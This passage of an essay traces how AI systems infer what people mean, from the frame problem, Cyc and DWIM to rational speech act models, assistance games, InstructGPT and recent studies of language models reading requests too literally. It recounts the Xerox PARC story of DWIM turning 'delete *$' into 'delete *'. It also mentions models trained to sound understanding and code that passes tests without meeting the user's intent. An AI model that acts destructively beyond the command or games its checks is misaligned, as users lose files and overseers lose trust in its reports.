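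Bar-Hillel heard the paper at a conference in Teddington, England, and said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that the conclusion didn't follow in any serious sense, because calling a taxi might be cheaper and the right choice depends on the time, the distance and thousands of other things. He also asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy replied that he had wanted a small example for studying the reasoning involved. He thought the example already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that once somebody solved them, making the model more complex would be easy.

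### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy was at least right that small examples contain serious difficulties. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action changes without having to list everything it doesn't change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules to illustrate the problem. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. It should now be blue and in the garden, but the rules prove only that it is in the garden, because they don't include the fact that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

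The programmer can add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But larger systems need many more of these statements. A kitchen robot with 10 possible actions and 20 facts to track has 10 × 20 = 200 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes only one fact, the programmer has to write a statement for each of the other 190 pairs, such as that opening the fridge doesn't change the colour of the teapot. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 facts, the programmer would have to write nearly ten million.

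It would be much better to have a single general rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Ordinary logic can't express this rule, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, new information can make you withdraw one. In McCarthy's example, you learn that he has a car and think of asking him for a ride. You give up the idea when you learn that the car is in for repair, then take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour.

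Researchers developed formal systems that could withdraw conclusions in this way, but getting them to work was hard. In the Yale shooting problem, a well-known test case from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. A system that assumes as little unexplained change as possible can't determine whether the victim dies or the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Later systems dealt with such cases, and the encyclopedia calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", so nobody has to write the ten million statements.

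### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Philosophers still discuss a wider version of the problem. Suppose the robot takes a cup out of the cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the teapot hasn't. A robot that knew as much as a person couldn't check every fact each time it moved an arm, but if it considered only the cup, it would lose track of the spoon. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and held that no limit can be set in advance on what might be relevant.

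A programmer could try writing rules for relevance. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that there is now a bare patch of shelf. But then the robot has to recognize which situation it is in, which also requires picking out the relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that this leads to "a regress of contexts", in which each set of rules needs another to determine when it applies. In his view, people's background understanding of the world isn't a set of rules. People cope with an open-ended variety of situations, whereas classical AI succeeded in domains like chess, where a programmer could fix in advance what might matter.

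People overlook spoons too, and some researchers have replied that a machine only needs to be about as good as we are at stopping in the right place. Fodor answered that this leaves open where the right place is.

 

Dreyfus's argument is strongest against attempts to write the rules down. It is much weaker against a machine that determines what matters in some other way, although some philosophers think neural networks face a version of the problem too.

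### Mycin and the cholera patient

Engineers ran into this problem in practice with expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists. These systems often performed very well in the conditions their designers had anticipated but failed suddenly just outside them. Researchers call this brittleness. McCarthy added that such programs usually don't detect their own limitations.

McCarthy's main example was Mycin, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms, laboratory tests and suspected organisms, and the physician answered in single words or stock phrases. Mycin matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. According to McCarthy, when people used it as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

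Mycin's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals or death. When told in a test that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before that. Mycin was not in regular use, and a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, but the program gave no sign that anything was missing. When given a bacterium it had no entry for, it at least replied "unrecognized response".

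McCarthy didn't think every program needed common sense. Chess programs did without it, and he wasn't sure Mycin needed any as long as the physician had some.

### Writing common sense down by hand

In the 1980s, a program diagnosed the computer scientist Doug Lenat's Chevy with measles, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). Lenat spent about 40 years on Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down the common sense that such programs lacked. In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out, and that a program with enough general knowledge would be less brittle.

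Cyc contained facts too obvious to print in an encyclopedia. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) lists some of them: you have to be awake to eat, and cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives you two lumps of peanut butter, though half a table isn't a table. By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years on the project and written roughly a million such statements.

To find missing knowledge, the team looked in ordinary texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader to fill something in. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". So someone had to tell Cyc that horses have heads and barns have roofs. That person would then try to generalize the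 fact, for instance to "animals have heads", and add that a thing with a head normally has only one and that two horses don't share a head.

Cyc's builders tried to state enough for the machine to deduce the rest, and good generalizations saved them a lot of work. Stating separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million rules. The team instead gave Cyc the biological classification system and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

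Cyc also had trouble with deduction. Its general-purpose program for proving conclusions was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. About ten years before the 2023 paper, the team quietly switched it off, leaving Cyc to rely on more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, such as one that recognizes quadratic equations and applies the quadratic formula.

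Lenat and Marcus say Cyc contained tens of millions of hand-written statements and took 2,000 person-years of work. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives about 30 million statements and a cost of $200 million, and concludes that the project failed. Lenat would have disagreed, and Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use after 31 years.

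But Lenat had also expected that once the hand-written knowledge reached a critical mass, Cyc would gather more by reading and learning, starting in the mid-1990s. In 2023, he and Marcus were still describing people who wrote and checked each statement by hand, so by Lenat's own standard the plan didn't work. Cyc may never have been able to capture some knowledge anyway, since Lenat and Marcus doubted that even English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. People use this tacit knowledge but cannot fully put it into words, and economists call the difficulty this creates for automation Polanyi's paradox.

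### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to require the knowledge Cyc's team was writing down. The test uses pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and "it" refers to the trophy. The second sentence has "small" in place of "large", and "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it will do no better than guessing.

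Lenat had used a similar pair of sentences in 1995, in which police arrest demonstrators because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. He wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not settle who "they" refers to in such sentences.

Hand-written knowledge didn't resolve them either. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 contest in which six programs tried 60 related pronoun problems, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only what the published examples needed, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

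Then language models quickly overtook them. In May 2019, a model trained on large amounts of text, and then to some extent on similar problems, got 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. By November, another reached 90.1%. Lenat was wrong about what a machine could learn from statistics, at least for sentences like these.

It is harder to say what the models had learned. Some of the sentences contained clues that their writers had missed. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". A program can work out which house "it" means without understanding house moves, because people write "moving out of his old house" far more often than "moving out of his new house". When other researchers corrected for such clues, for lenient scoring and for leaks from the training data, the models' scores dropped significantly. Models that answered correctly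 also often failed to pick the right explanation.

Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom developed the test with Levesque, concluded that it had not measured common sense. A model might use the fact that small things fit into large ones to work out what a pronoun refers to, but be unable to use that fact for anything else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that people would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding.

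Lenat and Marcus collected some stranger failures in 2023. ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Newer models have since replaced that one, and a handful of odd answers can't show how often a system fails. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) argues that language models have remained brittle as their use has spread. It also says that Cyc has had a lukewarm reception outside Lenat's company, possibly because the system is closed. The paper favours explicit reasoning over pattern matching, so its judgement of language models isn't neutral, but the models' high scores on Winograd schemas don't refute it.

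### Does it matter that nobody can finish the list?

Step 3 is true. Nora couldn't finish her instructions for making tea, and 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc didn't finish writing down everyday knowledge about the world. But step 3 is just as true of instructions to people, so it can't by itself show that machines will be ineffective.

Step 4 (computers are effective only where people have spelled the task out) also depends on machines getting details only from people who state them. That fits Mycin well, but it fits Cyc less well, since Cyc could deduce things that nobody had entered, and it doesn't fit the language models that solved the Winograd schemas. Nobody gave those models a rule about trophies and suitcases. They got whatever they used, some of it probably shallow, from text that people had written for other purposes, and they did far better than the programs with hand-written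 rules.

Learning doesn't get rid of brittleness, though, and it can make the weak spots harder to find. A careful reader could have noticed that Mycin's rules never mention death, but a trained model has no list of rules for anyone to read.

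## How a machine can work out what was meant

A program can follow its code exactly and still do something other than what its user typed, if the code includes a procedure for guessing what the user meant. Programmers have had such procedures since the late 1960s, when Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM ("do what I mean") for a dialect of the programming language Lisp that grew into the Interlisp system. Teitelman (1977), in *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant*, dated the start of his work to 1969, while *Background and Acknowledgements*, from a later Interlisp manual, puts DWIM's introduction in 1968. A colleague who had discussed the project with Teitelman for months still rushed excitedly into his office when the finished system corrected an error.

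### How DWIM corrected mistakes

DWIM ran only when Lisp encountered a name that had no function definition or value. Lisp would normally stop with an error, but DWIM first tried to find the name the user had intended. If it succeeded, the computation continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

In *Automated programmering*, Teitelman (1972) describes a user who types DEFIN instead of DEFINE while writing a function called FACT. No function called DEFIN exists, but DEFINE is very close, so DWIM prints "=DEFINE" and carries out the request. The user then tries the new function but types FATC. DWIM corrects this too, because the system keeps a list of the names the user works with, and FACT is now on it. Inside the function, the user has typed NN instead of N, and DWIM picks N because that is the name of the function's input.

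DWIM's spelling corrector compared the unknown word with a list of known ones. According to *Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of an Interlisp manual from the 1970s, two words counted as closer the fewer places they disagreed in and the more letters the longer one had. A rough version of this measure divides the length of the longer word by the number of disagreements. PRTTYPRNT and PRETTYPRINT disagree in two places and score 11 / 2 = 5.5, while CS and CONS also disagree in two places but score 4 / 2 = 2. Swapped or doubled letters, which are common typing slips, didn't count as disagreements. DWIM made no correction if the best candidate was too far off or if two candidates tied, as CONS and COND do for CONZ.

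DWIM could also correct some shift-key mistakes. On the keyboards of the time, the parentheses shared keys with 8 and 9, so a user who typed 8SUB1 probably meant (SUB1. DWIM filled in some omissions too. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter describes a version in which a user could write a small unnamed function without listing its inputs, and DWIM would supply a single input called X.

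Whether DWIM asked for permission depended on where the mistake was. If the user had just typed a misspelled command, DWIM corrected it without asking and reported what it had done. Before changing a stored program, it asked in "cautious" mode but mostly not in "trusting" mode. For a few repairs to stored programs, such as turning a 9 into a parenthesis, it asked in both modes. If the user didn't answer within a set time, DWIM usually assumed the answer was yes, since the user might have started a long computation and left the room. A user who wanted time to think could press the space bar to make DWIM wait indefinitely.

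According to its manual, DWIM was for mistakes that another Lisp programmer could correct without knowing the program's purpose. It would not have helped the shop manager, whose credit-limit program ran without errors. Teitelman considered his system a first step, and hoped that representing the intent behind a request would eventually let users be less specific.

### The command that deleted too much

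The manual also argued that DWIM's wrong guesses did no harm, because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. If DWIM guessed wrong, the user could interrupt it, undo the change and make the right correction. A footnote noted a possible exception, in which a wrong guess sets off something destructive before the user can stop it, but added that this had not happened yet.

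Something very similar did happen, if a story in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, is true. According to its entry *DWIM*, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. The text editor there put a dollar sign at the end of backup files' names. A programmer who wanted to free some disk space typed `delete *$` to delete the backups. The system reported that there were none, interpreted the command as `delete *`, and began deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen.

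The story is undated folklore and may be embellished, but the mistake is plausible because `delete *` is only one character away from what he typed. A computer that took his command literally would have deleted nothing, and he would have been happy with that.

Teitelman had written DWIM to fix his own typing errors, according to the same entry, so it often miscorrected other people's, and some of them said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". An Interlisp guide warns that DWIM may read an unknown function name with a hyphen, such as MY-FUNCTION, as an instruction to subtract FUNCTION from MY, and change the program accordingly. A critic wrote in *Re* (2001), a newsgroup post about error handling, that DWIM never had quite enough information to guess the right correction, and that the corrected code was usually worse than the original.

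A different objection comes from a Lisp textbook passage that Daly (2023) posted for other Interlisp enthusiasts in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*. It concerns similar leniency, such as accepting (1 + 2) in a language where the plus sign belongs at the front. According to the textbook, the more input a system accepts, the fewer mistakes show up as errors, so programmers miss some that would have been easy to find.

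Teitelman claimed that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error". His statistics from 11 sessions by eight users show how many spelling corrections DWIM made but not how many were right, so they can't confirm or refute the claim.

### What hearers add to the words

DWIM dealt with words that the machine didn't recognise. Much more often, people use familiar words but mean more than they literally say, as the manager did with "never paid late". The philosopher Paul Grice developed an influential account of how hearers work out what such speakers mean. As *Saying, meaning, and implicating* explains, he started from the idea that a speaker who means something intends the hearer to recognise that very intention. Communication succeeds if the hearer does. Grice used the word "implicature" for something a speaker means without saying it.

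Hearers can work out implicatures because they assume that speakers are cooperating. Under Grice's Cooperative Principle, which PhilPapers quotes, people should contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under his more specific maxims, which the course handout *Grice's System* lists, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly.

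Suppose the manager asks a clerk whether the customers have paid, and the clerk says, "Some of them have." This would be literally true even if all of them had. But the manager assumes that the clerk knows the accounts and is trying to help. "All of them have" would have been more informative and just as short, so the clerk would have said it if it were true. The manager concludes that some customers haven't paid. This is pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker meant from the words, the context and what else the speaker could have said.

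The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems for theories of this type. The theories predict implicatures that nobody hears. For example, "Ahmed bought a coat" is less informative than "Ahmed bought a red coat", but doesn't suggest that the coat was some other colour. The maxims can also clash, as when a speaker can't be more informative without guessing. And speakers often have other goals. A clerk embarrassed about the unpaid bills, for example, may say "some" to avoid saying "very few".

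People manage with principles this loose. A programmer who wants a machine to draw the same inferences needs something more definite than "be relevant".

### Calculating what "blue" refers to

The rational speech act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses Grice's idea as arithmetic. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. A speaker has one of them in mind, can use only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and says "blue".

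The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who assigns equal probability to every object the word is true of and none to the rest.

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model then assumes that the speaker tends to choose words that would help this literal listener. More exactly, the speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to the chance that the literal listener would pick the right object after hearing it. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give the literal listener a chance of 1/2, so the speaker says "blue" with probability

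(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2

For the blue circle, "blue" gives a chance of 1/2 but "circle" gives certainty, so the speaker says "blue" with probability

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3

A speaker with the green square in mind never says "blue".

Finally, a listener who knows all this works backwards from the word to the object. If the three objects were equally likely to begin with, the probabilities after hearing "blue" are

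blue square: (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

blue circle: (1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

The listener leans towards the square because a speaker who had the circle in mind could have used a better word.

The result depends on how carefully the listener assumes the speaker chooses words, and on what the listener knew beforehand. If the listener assumes a more careful speaker, who chooses words in proportion to the squares of the same chances, the probability of saying "blue" for the circle falls to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5, and the probability that "blue" means the blue square rises to about 0.71. If the speaker was twice as likely to be talking about the circle as about either square, the original calculation gives the blue square a probability of only 0.43, and the circle becomes the better guess.

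A computer that runs this calculation executes every division literally. Nobody tells it that "blue" refers to the blue square, and the word doesn't always mean that. So the model is a counterexample to the assumption behind step 4 of the argument, that a machine can get a detail only if a person states it. But it is a very small one, because the programmer had to list all the objects and words, and nobody can list everything a person might have said in an ordinary conversation.

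### Working out a goal from what someone does

People also show what they want by what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes people's behaviour and infers which objective would best explain it. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values, considered this the most promising approach, according to *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine. The columnist had learned to program on a machine with a DWIM ("do what I mean") command, which worked surprisingly often, and saw in it a small version of the alignment problem.

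Suppose that the shop manager goes through the customer list by hand while a machine watches. The machine considers two possible goals, rewarding everyone with no late payments and rewarding only people who bought something and paid on time. It starts by giving each a probability of 1/2, and it assumes that the manager's decisions match the real goal 90 per cent of the time. The manager passes over Carlos, who bought nothing. That decision has a probability of 0.1 under the goal of rewarding everyone with no late payments and 0.9 under the other, so the machine now gives the narrower goal

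(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

When the manager also passes over Emil, the figure rises to about 0.99, so the machine has inferred the condition that the manager forgot to mention.

But the same decisions would fit other goals, such as rewarding everyone who spent more than a certain amount, and the machine can't infer a goal it never considers. The Quanta column adds that people are often irrational and act against their own values, that those values change over a lifetime, and that it isn't clear whose values a machine should learn. Its author also thought that ideas like kindness were much more complex and context-dependent than anything the method had mastered.

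In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley built a formal model around a machine's uncertainty about what a person wants. Researchers now call it an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, which measures how well the outcome meets the person's objective, but only the person knows that objective. The machine starts with a probability for each possible objective and revises these probabilities as it observes the person, treating instructions, corrections and decisions to switch it off as evidence of what the person wants.

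This gives the machine a reason to let the person overrule it. Suppose the machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that the manager would want to raise Emil's limit. Raising it is worth 10 if the manager wants it and −10 if not, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the machine raises the limit without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it proposes the change and the manager approves it only when it is right, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

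The advantage disappears if the machine is already certain, because it then expects to learn nothing from the manager's reply. The advantage also depends on the manager's judgement. If the manager were wrong 40 per cent of the time, proposing the change would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is no better than going ahead.

### When to ask

In that example there was no penalty for taking up the manager's time, but in practice there is. Teitelman pointed out that a user who has mentally finished a task and is thinking several steps ahead loses more than a few seconds by having to go back to it. A machine that asked about every uncertainty would be as tiresome as the house guest who wakes Nora to ask about the tea.

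The rule is to ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of the question. If p is the probability that the machine's best guess is right, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the cost of asking, the machine should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong guess loses 10 points and asking a question loses 1. A machine that is 70 per cent confident has an expected loss from guessing of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it should ask. At 95 per cent the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it should act. The two options are equally good at 90 per cent. This assumes the person's answer will settle the matter, and a question is worth less if it might not.

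A machine should be surer of its guess before acting on it when a mistake would do more harm. If a wrong guess is 1,000 times as bad as having to ask, the machine should ask unless it is at least 99.9 per cent sure. DWIM corrected typed commands without asking, which made sense for a misspelled function name because a wrong guess was usually easy to undo. At Xerox PARC, the same automatic correction also applied to commands that deleted files, where a wrong guess could be harder to undo.

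A machine also has more reason to ask what was meant when an instruction affects many people. Asking the manager whether "never paid late" includes people who bought nothing takes no longer for five million customers than for five, but a wrong guess about five million does far more damage, so the machine should ask even if it is almost certain.

### Training language models to follow instructions

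In the worked examples, a programmer lists the possible meanings or goals in advance. Language models don't need such a list because they learn from a very large number of examples. However, a model that has learned only to predict text follows instructions poorly. Given "List three ways to remove a coffee stain", it may continue with a similar request about red wine, because such requests often appear in lists.

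OpenAI published an influential remedy in 2022 under the name InstructGPT. It started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text, and worked in three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to sample instructions, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same instruction. The researchers used the rankings to train another network, called a reward model, to give each response a score.
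3. The researchers adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning, so that responses with higher scores became more likely. They subtracted a penalty if it drifted too far from the model that imitated the contractors.

The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction about which response a person would prefer. If response A scores a and response B scores b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

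1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers A is about 0.73. If the contractor actually preferred B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Researchers had already taught a robot to do backflips in a similar way, as Quanta Magazine recounts. People watched short clips of its attempts and chose the best one, so nobody had to define a backflip.

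OpenAI told the contractors that being helpful included answering the question a user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it wrongly. So a response that followed the user's words but didn't help would tend to get a low score, and the contractors' inferences about what users meant became part of the training. They preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This suggests that size wasn't GPT-3's main problem. It could probably produce many of the right answers already, but its training had done little to make it produce them on request.

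In this training, the researchers rewarded responses that people liked. They didn't program in a rational speech act calculation or any other method of inference, so the network may produce those responses by something like Grice's reasoning, by cruder associations, or by a mixture.

Developers have added several methods since 2022. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published that December, a model compares responses against written principles, replacing many of the human judgements. OpenAI researchers described in 2024 how they trained models to rank instructions by source, with a developer's instructions above a user's and a user's above text the model finds on a web page. Developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. Many models reason at length in writing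 before they answer, which lets them compare different readings of a request. Agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, can look for the missing detail themselves. An agent working for the shop could open the sales records, find that two of the customers had bought nothing, and ask about them.

Automatic checks bring back a problem Smith identified in 1985, because code can pass every test and still not be what the user wanted. A model that correctly works out what somebody meant may also not act on it.

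### When the inference is wrong

All of these methods guess what someone left unsaid, and the guess depends on assumptions about the person. The listener who gave the blue square a probability of 0.6 assumed that the speaker knew all four words. Suppose the speaker is still learning English and doesn't know the word "circle". The speaker's only true word for the blue circle is then "blue", so the probability of saying it is 1. A listener who knew this would give the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3 and the blue circle 2/3. The first listener would still choose the square and be wrong most of the time, even with correct arithmetic.

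The rule for asking has the same weakness, because it uses the machine's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose a machine reports 95 per cent confidence in a certain kind of case but is right only 70 per cent of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from guessing, so it doesn't ask, but its actual average loss is 3. A reward model can also go wrong if the contractors tend to prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. The reward model learns that preference, and training makes the language model better at sounding as if it has understood.

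Programmers can add a further inference, such as one about which words the speaker knows or how reliable the contractors are, but it will rest on its own assumptions. People also rely on assumptions when they interpret one another, and the clerk who would probably have left Carlos and Emil off the list might have misread a different request.

DWIM at least ran only after something had visibly failed, and it reported its corrections. When a language model takes "never paid late" to include people who never bought anything, no error appears. The list looks normal, and the manager has to read it to discover that Carlos and Emil are on it.

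## Do language models do what was said or what was meant?

Suppose the shop manager skips the programmer and asks a language model to list the customers who never paid late last year. If the model includes Carlos, who bought nothing, it has read the request too literally. Now suppose the manager is checking what the old program did and asks for everyone with no late payments, including people who bought nothing. If the model leaves Carlos out because lists of good payers don't usually include people who bought nothing, it has made the opposite mistake of departing from what the request says.

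Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found many cases of both mistakes. They also showed that a model can be good at guessing what someone meant but bad at recognizing when to ask.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules meant to keep their models from reading instructions too literally or too loosely. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. If a user pastes in an error message without a question, the model should infer that the user probably wants an explanation. But it shouldn't pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. For example, it may advise a user who has fallen out with a colleague, but it mustn't write to the colleague on its own initiative. When the user's intention is unclear, it should make a safe guess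 and state its assumptions, or ask. It should be more careful when it is acting as an agent and a misunderstanding would be hard to reverse.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word meaning "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments in it. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and the standards a user wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. So if the manager asks it to stop the credit-limit program from crashing, it should mention Carlos and Emil and leave the rule alone until the manager decides.

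The two companies differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI puts more weight on not overstepping, and Anthropic goes into more detail about the different kinds of things a person wants. Both documents describe aims, so they aren't evidence of how the models behave.

### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested models in a game where a speaker asks a builder to put coloured blocks on a grid. In one example, she asks for a stack of three green blocks behind an existing block, and then for "a yellow stack" to the right of the green stack. She doesn't say how high the yellow stack should be, but most people would make it three blocks high to match the green one. After each turn, the builder finds out what the speaker had in mind.

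The game has two speakers, who each give 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when the builder can safely assume that the new structure matches the last one. With Literal Lisa, that assumption is right for four of the 12 and wrong for eight, though the details she does give are reliable. A good builder should therefore learn to keep trusting the details Lisa gives, but stop assuming that the missing ones match the last structure.

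GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 30 sessions with no examples to learn from. They completed Pia's instructions as she intended in 98, 92.4 and 88.8 per cent of cases respectively. When an instruction was complete, all three built the right structure more than 95 per cent of the time, whoever gave it.

The models had more difficulty with Lisa. Where feedback suggested that the usual assumption would probably fail, Claude still made it in 92.4 per cent of cases, GPT in 79 per cent and Gemini in 70 per cent. Abandoning the assumption didn't reveal what to build instead, so GPT and Gemini were often guessing. The builders also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each turn. On incomplete instructions, GPT's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower.

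The human participants, who had followed the same instructions in an earlier experiment, lost more confidence than any of the models. Some participants kept making the usual assumption but felt less sure of it, and others began to vary their answers. GPT's behaviour over the session was the most like theirs. Gemini's responses still showed suspicion after Pia took over from Lisa, which was unusual among people.

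In another version of the game, the builder could ask one question per turn instead of rating its confidence. A correct structure earned it 10 points, a wrong one lost it 10, and each question lost it 5. A wrong guess was therefore 20 points worse than a right one. If p is the builder's probability of guessing right, the rule says it should ask when (1 − p) × 20 > 5, or when it is less than 75 per cent sure. Once it knows the speakers, it should never question Pia and should ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions.

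| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT had shown the clearest loss of confidence in Lisa but never asked her a question. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker, and with Pia it lost almost 60 points by asking for information it could have assumed. It also built fewer correct structures than Claude, so some of its errors presumably did not come from missing information.

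Half of the human participants typed at least one question, even though nobody answered. Those 40 people asked questions on 37.1 per cent of Lisa's turns and 27.5 per cent of Pia's, so they adjusted to the speaker, although they gained nothing from it. The models gained points from asking but hardly adjusted to the speaker.

When asked to compare the speakers, the models described Pia's instructions as easier to follow, but they also incorrectly described Lisa as leaving things out more often.

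The three models may be better than average at this, because Bila and colleagues chose them partly for expressing less confidence about ambiguous instructions in a pilot. Grok-4.1 and Llama 3 70B built about as accurately in the pilot but gave top confidence ratings throughout, so they weren't in the main experiment. The game also tests only one simple kind of inference, and newer models have replaced all three models tested.

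### Missing the hint

"I don't know how to start this assignment" is literally a statement about the speaker, but it is usually a request for help. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 remarks like this. Some hinted at a wish for information, some at a wish for guidance, and some mainly expressed a feeling. Fifty-one people and five models sorted the remarks into these three classes. GPT-4o matched the most common human answer on 26 of the 30, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 7B on 15, and GPT-3.5 on 10, which is what random guessing would get on average.

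All of these models are old, and two are very small. On a typical remark, only about 72 per cent of people chose the most common answer, so 26 out of 30 may be close to the best anyone could do on this test.

In a follow-up, 84 other people rated replies from a partly different set of models. They found the replies more relevant and better overall when the researchers had told the model what kind of remark it was answering. In practice, this helps only if someone has already identified the kind of remark.

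When models err on newer multiple-choice tests, they tend to choose the literal reading. In *PILAPS* (2026), a test of implied meaning in English and Chinese, literal readings were the most common type of error in 31 of 32 model-language pairings. On the test's constructed examples, they made up 79 per cent of the errors in English and 66 per cent in Chinese. People made literal errors too, but in longer dialogues these were a smaller share of their mistakes than of the models'. *VakyArth* (2026) found the same tendency in four models tested in Indian languages. When they got a question wrong, they picked the literal option 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent expected by chance.

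These are shares of the wrong answers, so they don't tell us how often the models were wrong. One explanation *PILAPS* suggests is that the literal option tends to share words or ideas with the original remark, so it stands out when a model is unsure.

Reasoning before answering may lead models to make more of these errors with "some" and "or". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) attributes literal readings of those words to the models' thinking modes. A model that thinks for long enough about the clerk's "Some of them have" may settle on the literal reading, which doesn't rule out that all the customers have paid. The paper warns that users could then get answers that are technically correct but miss what they meant.

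### How much the wording matters

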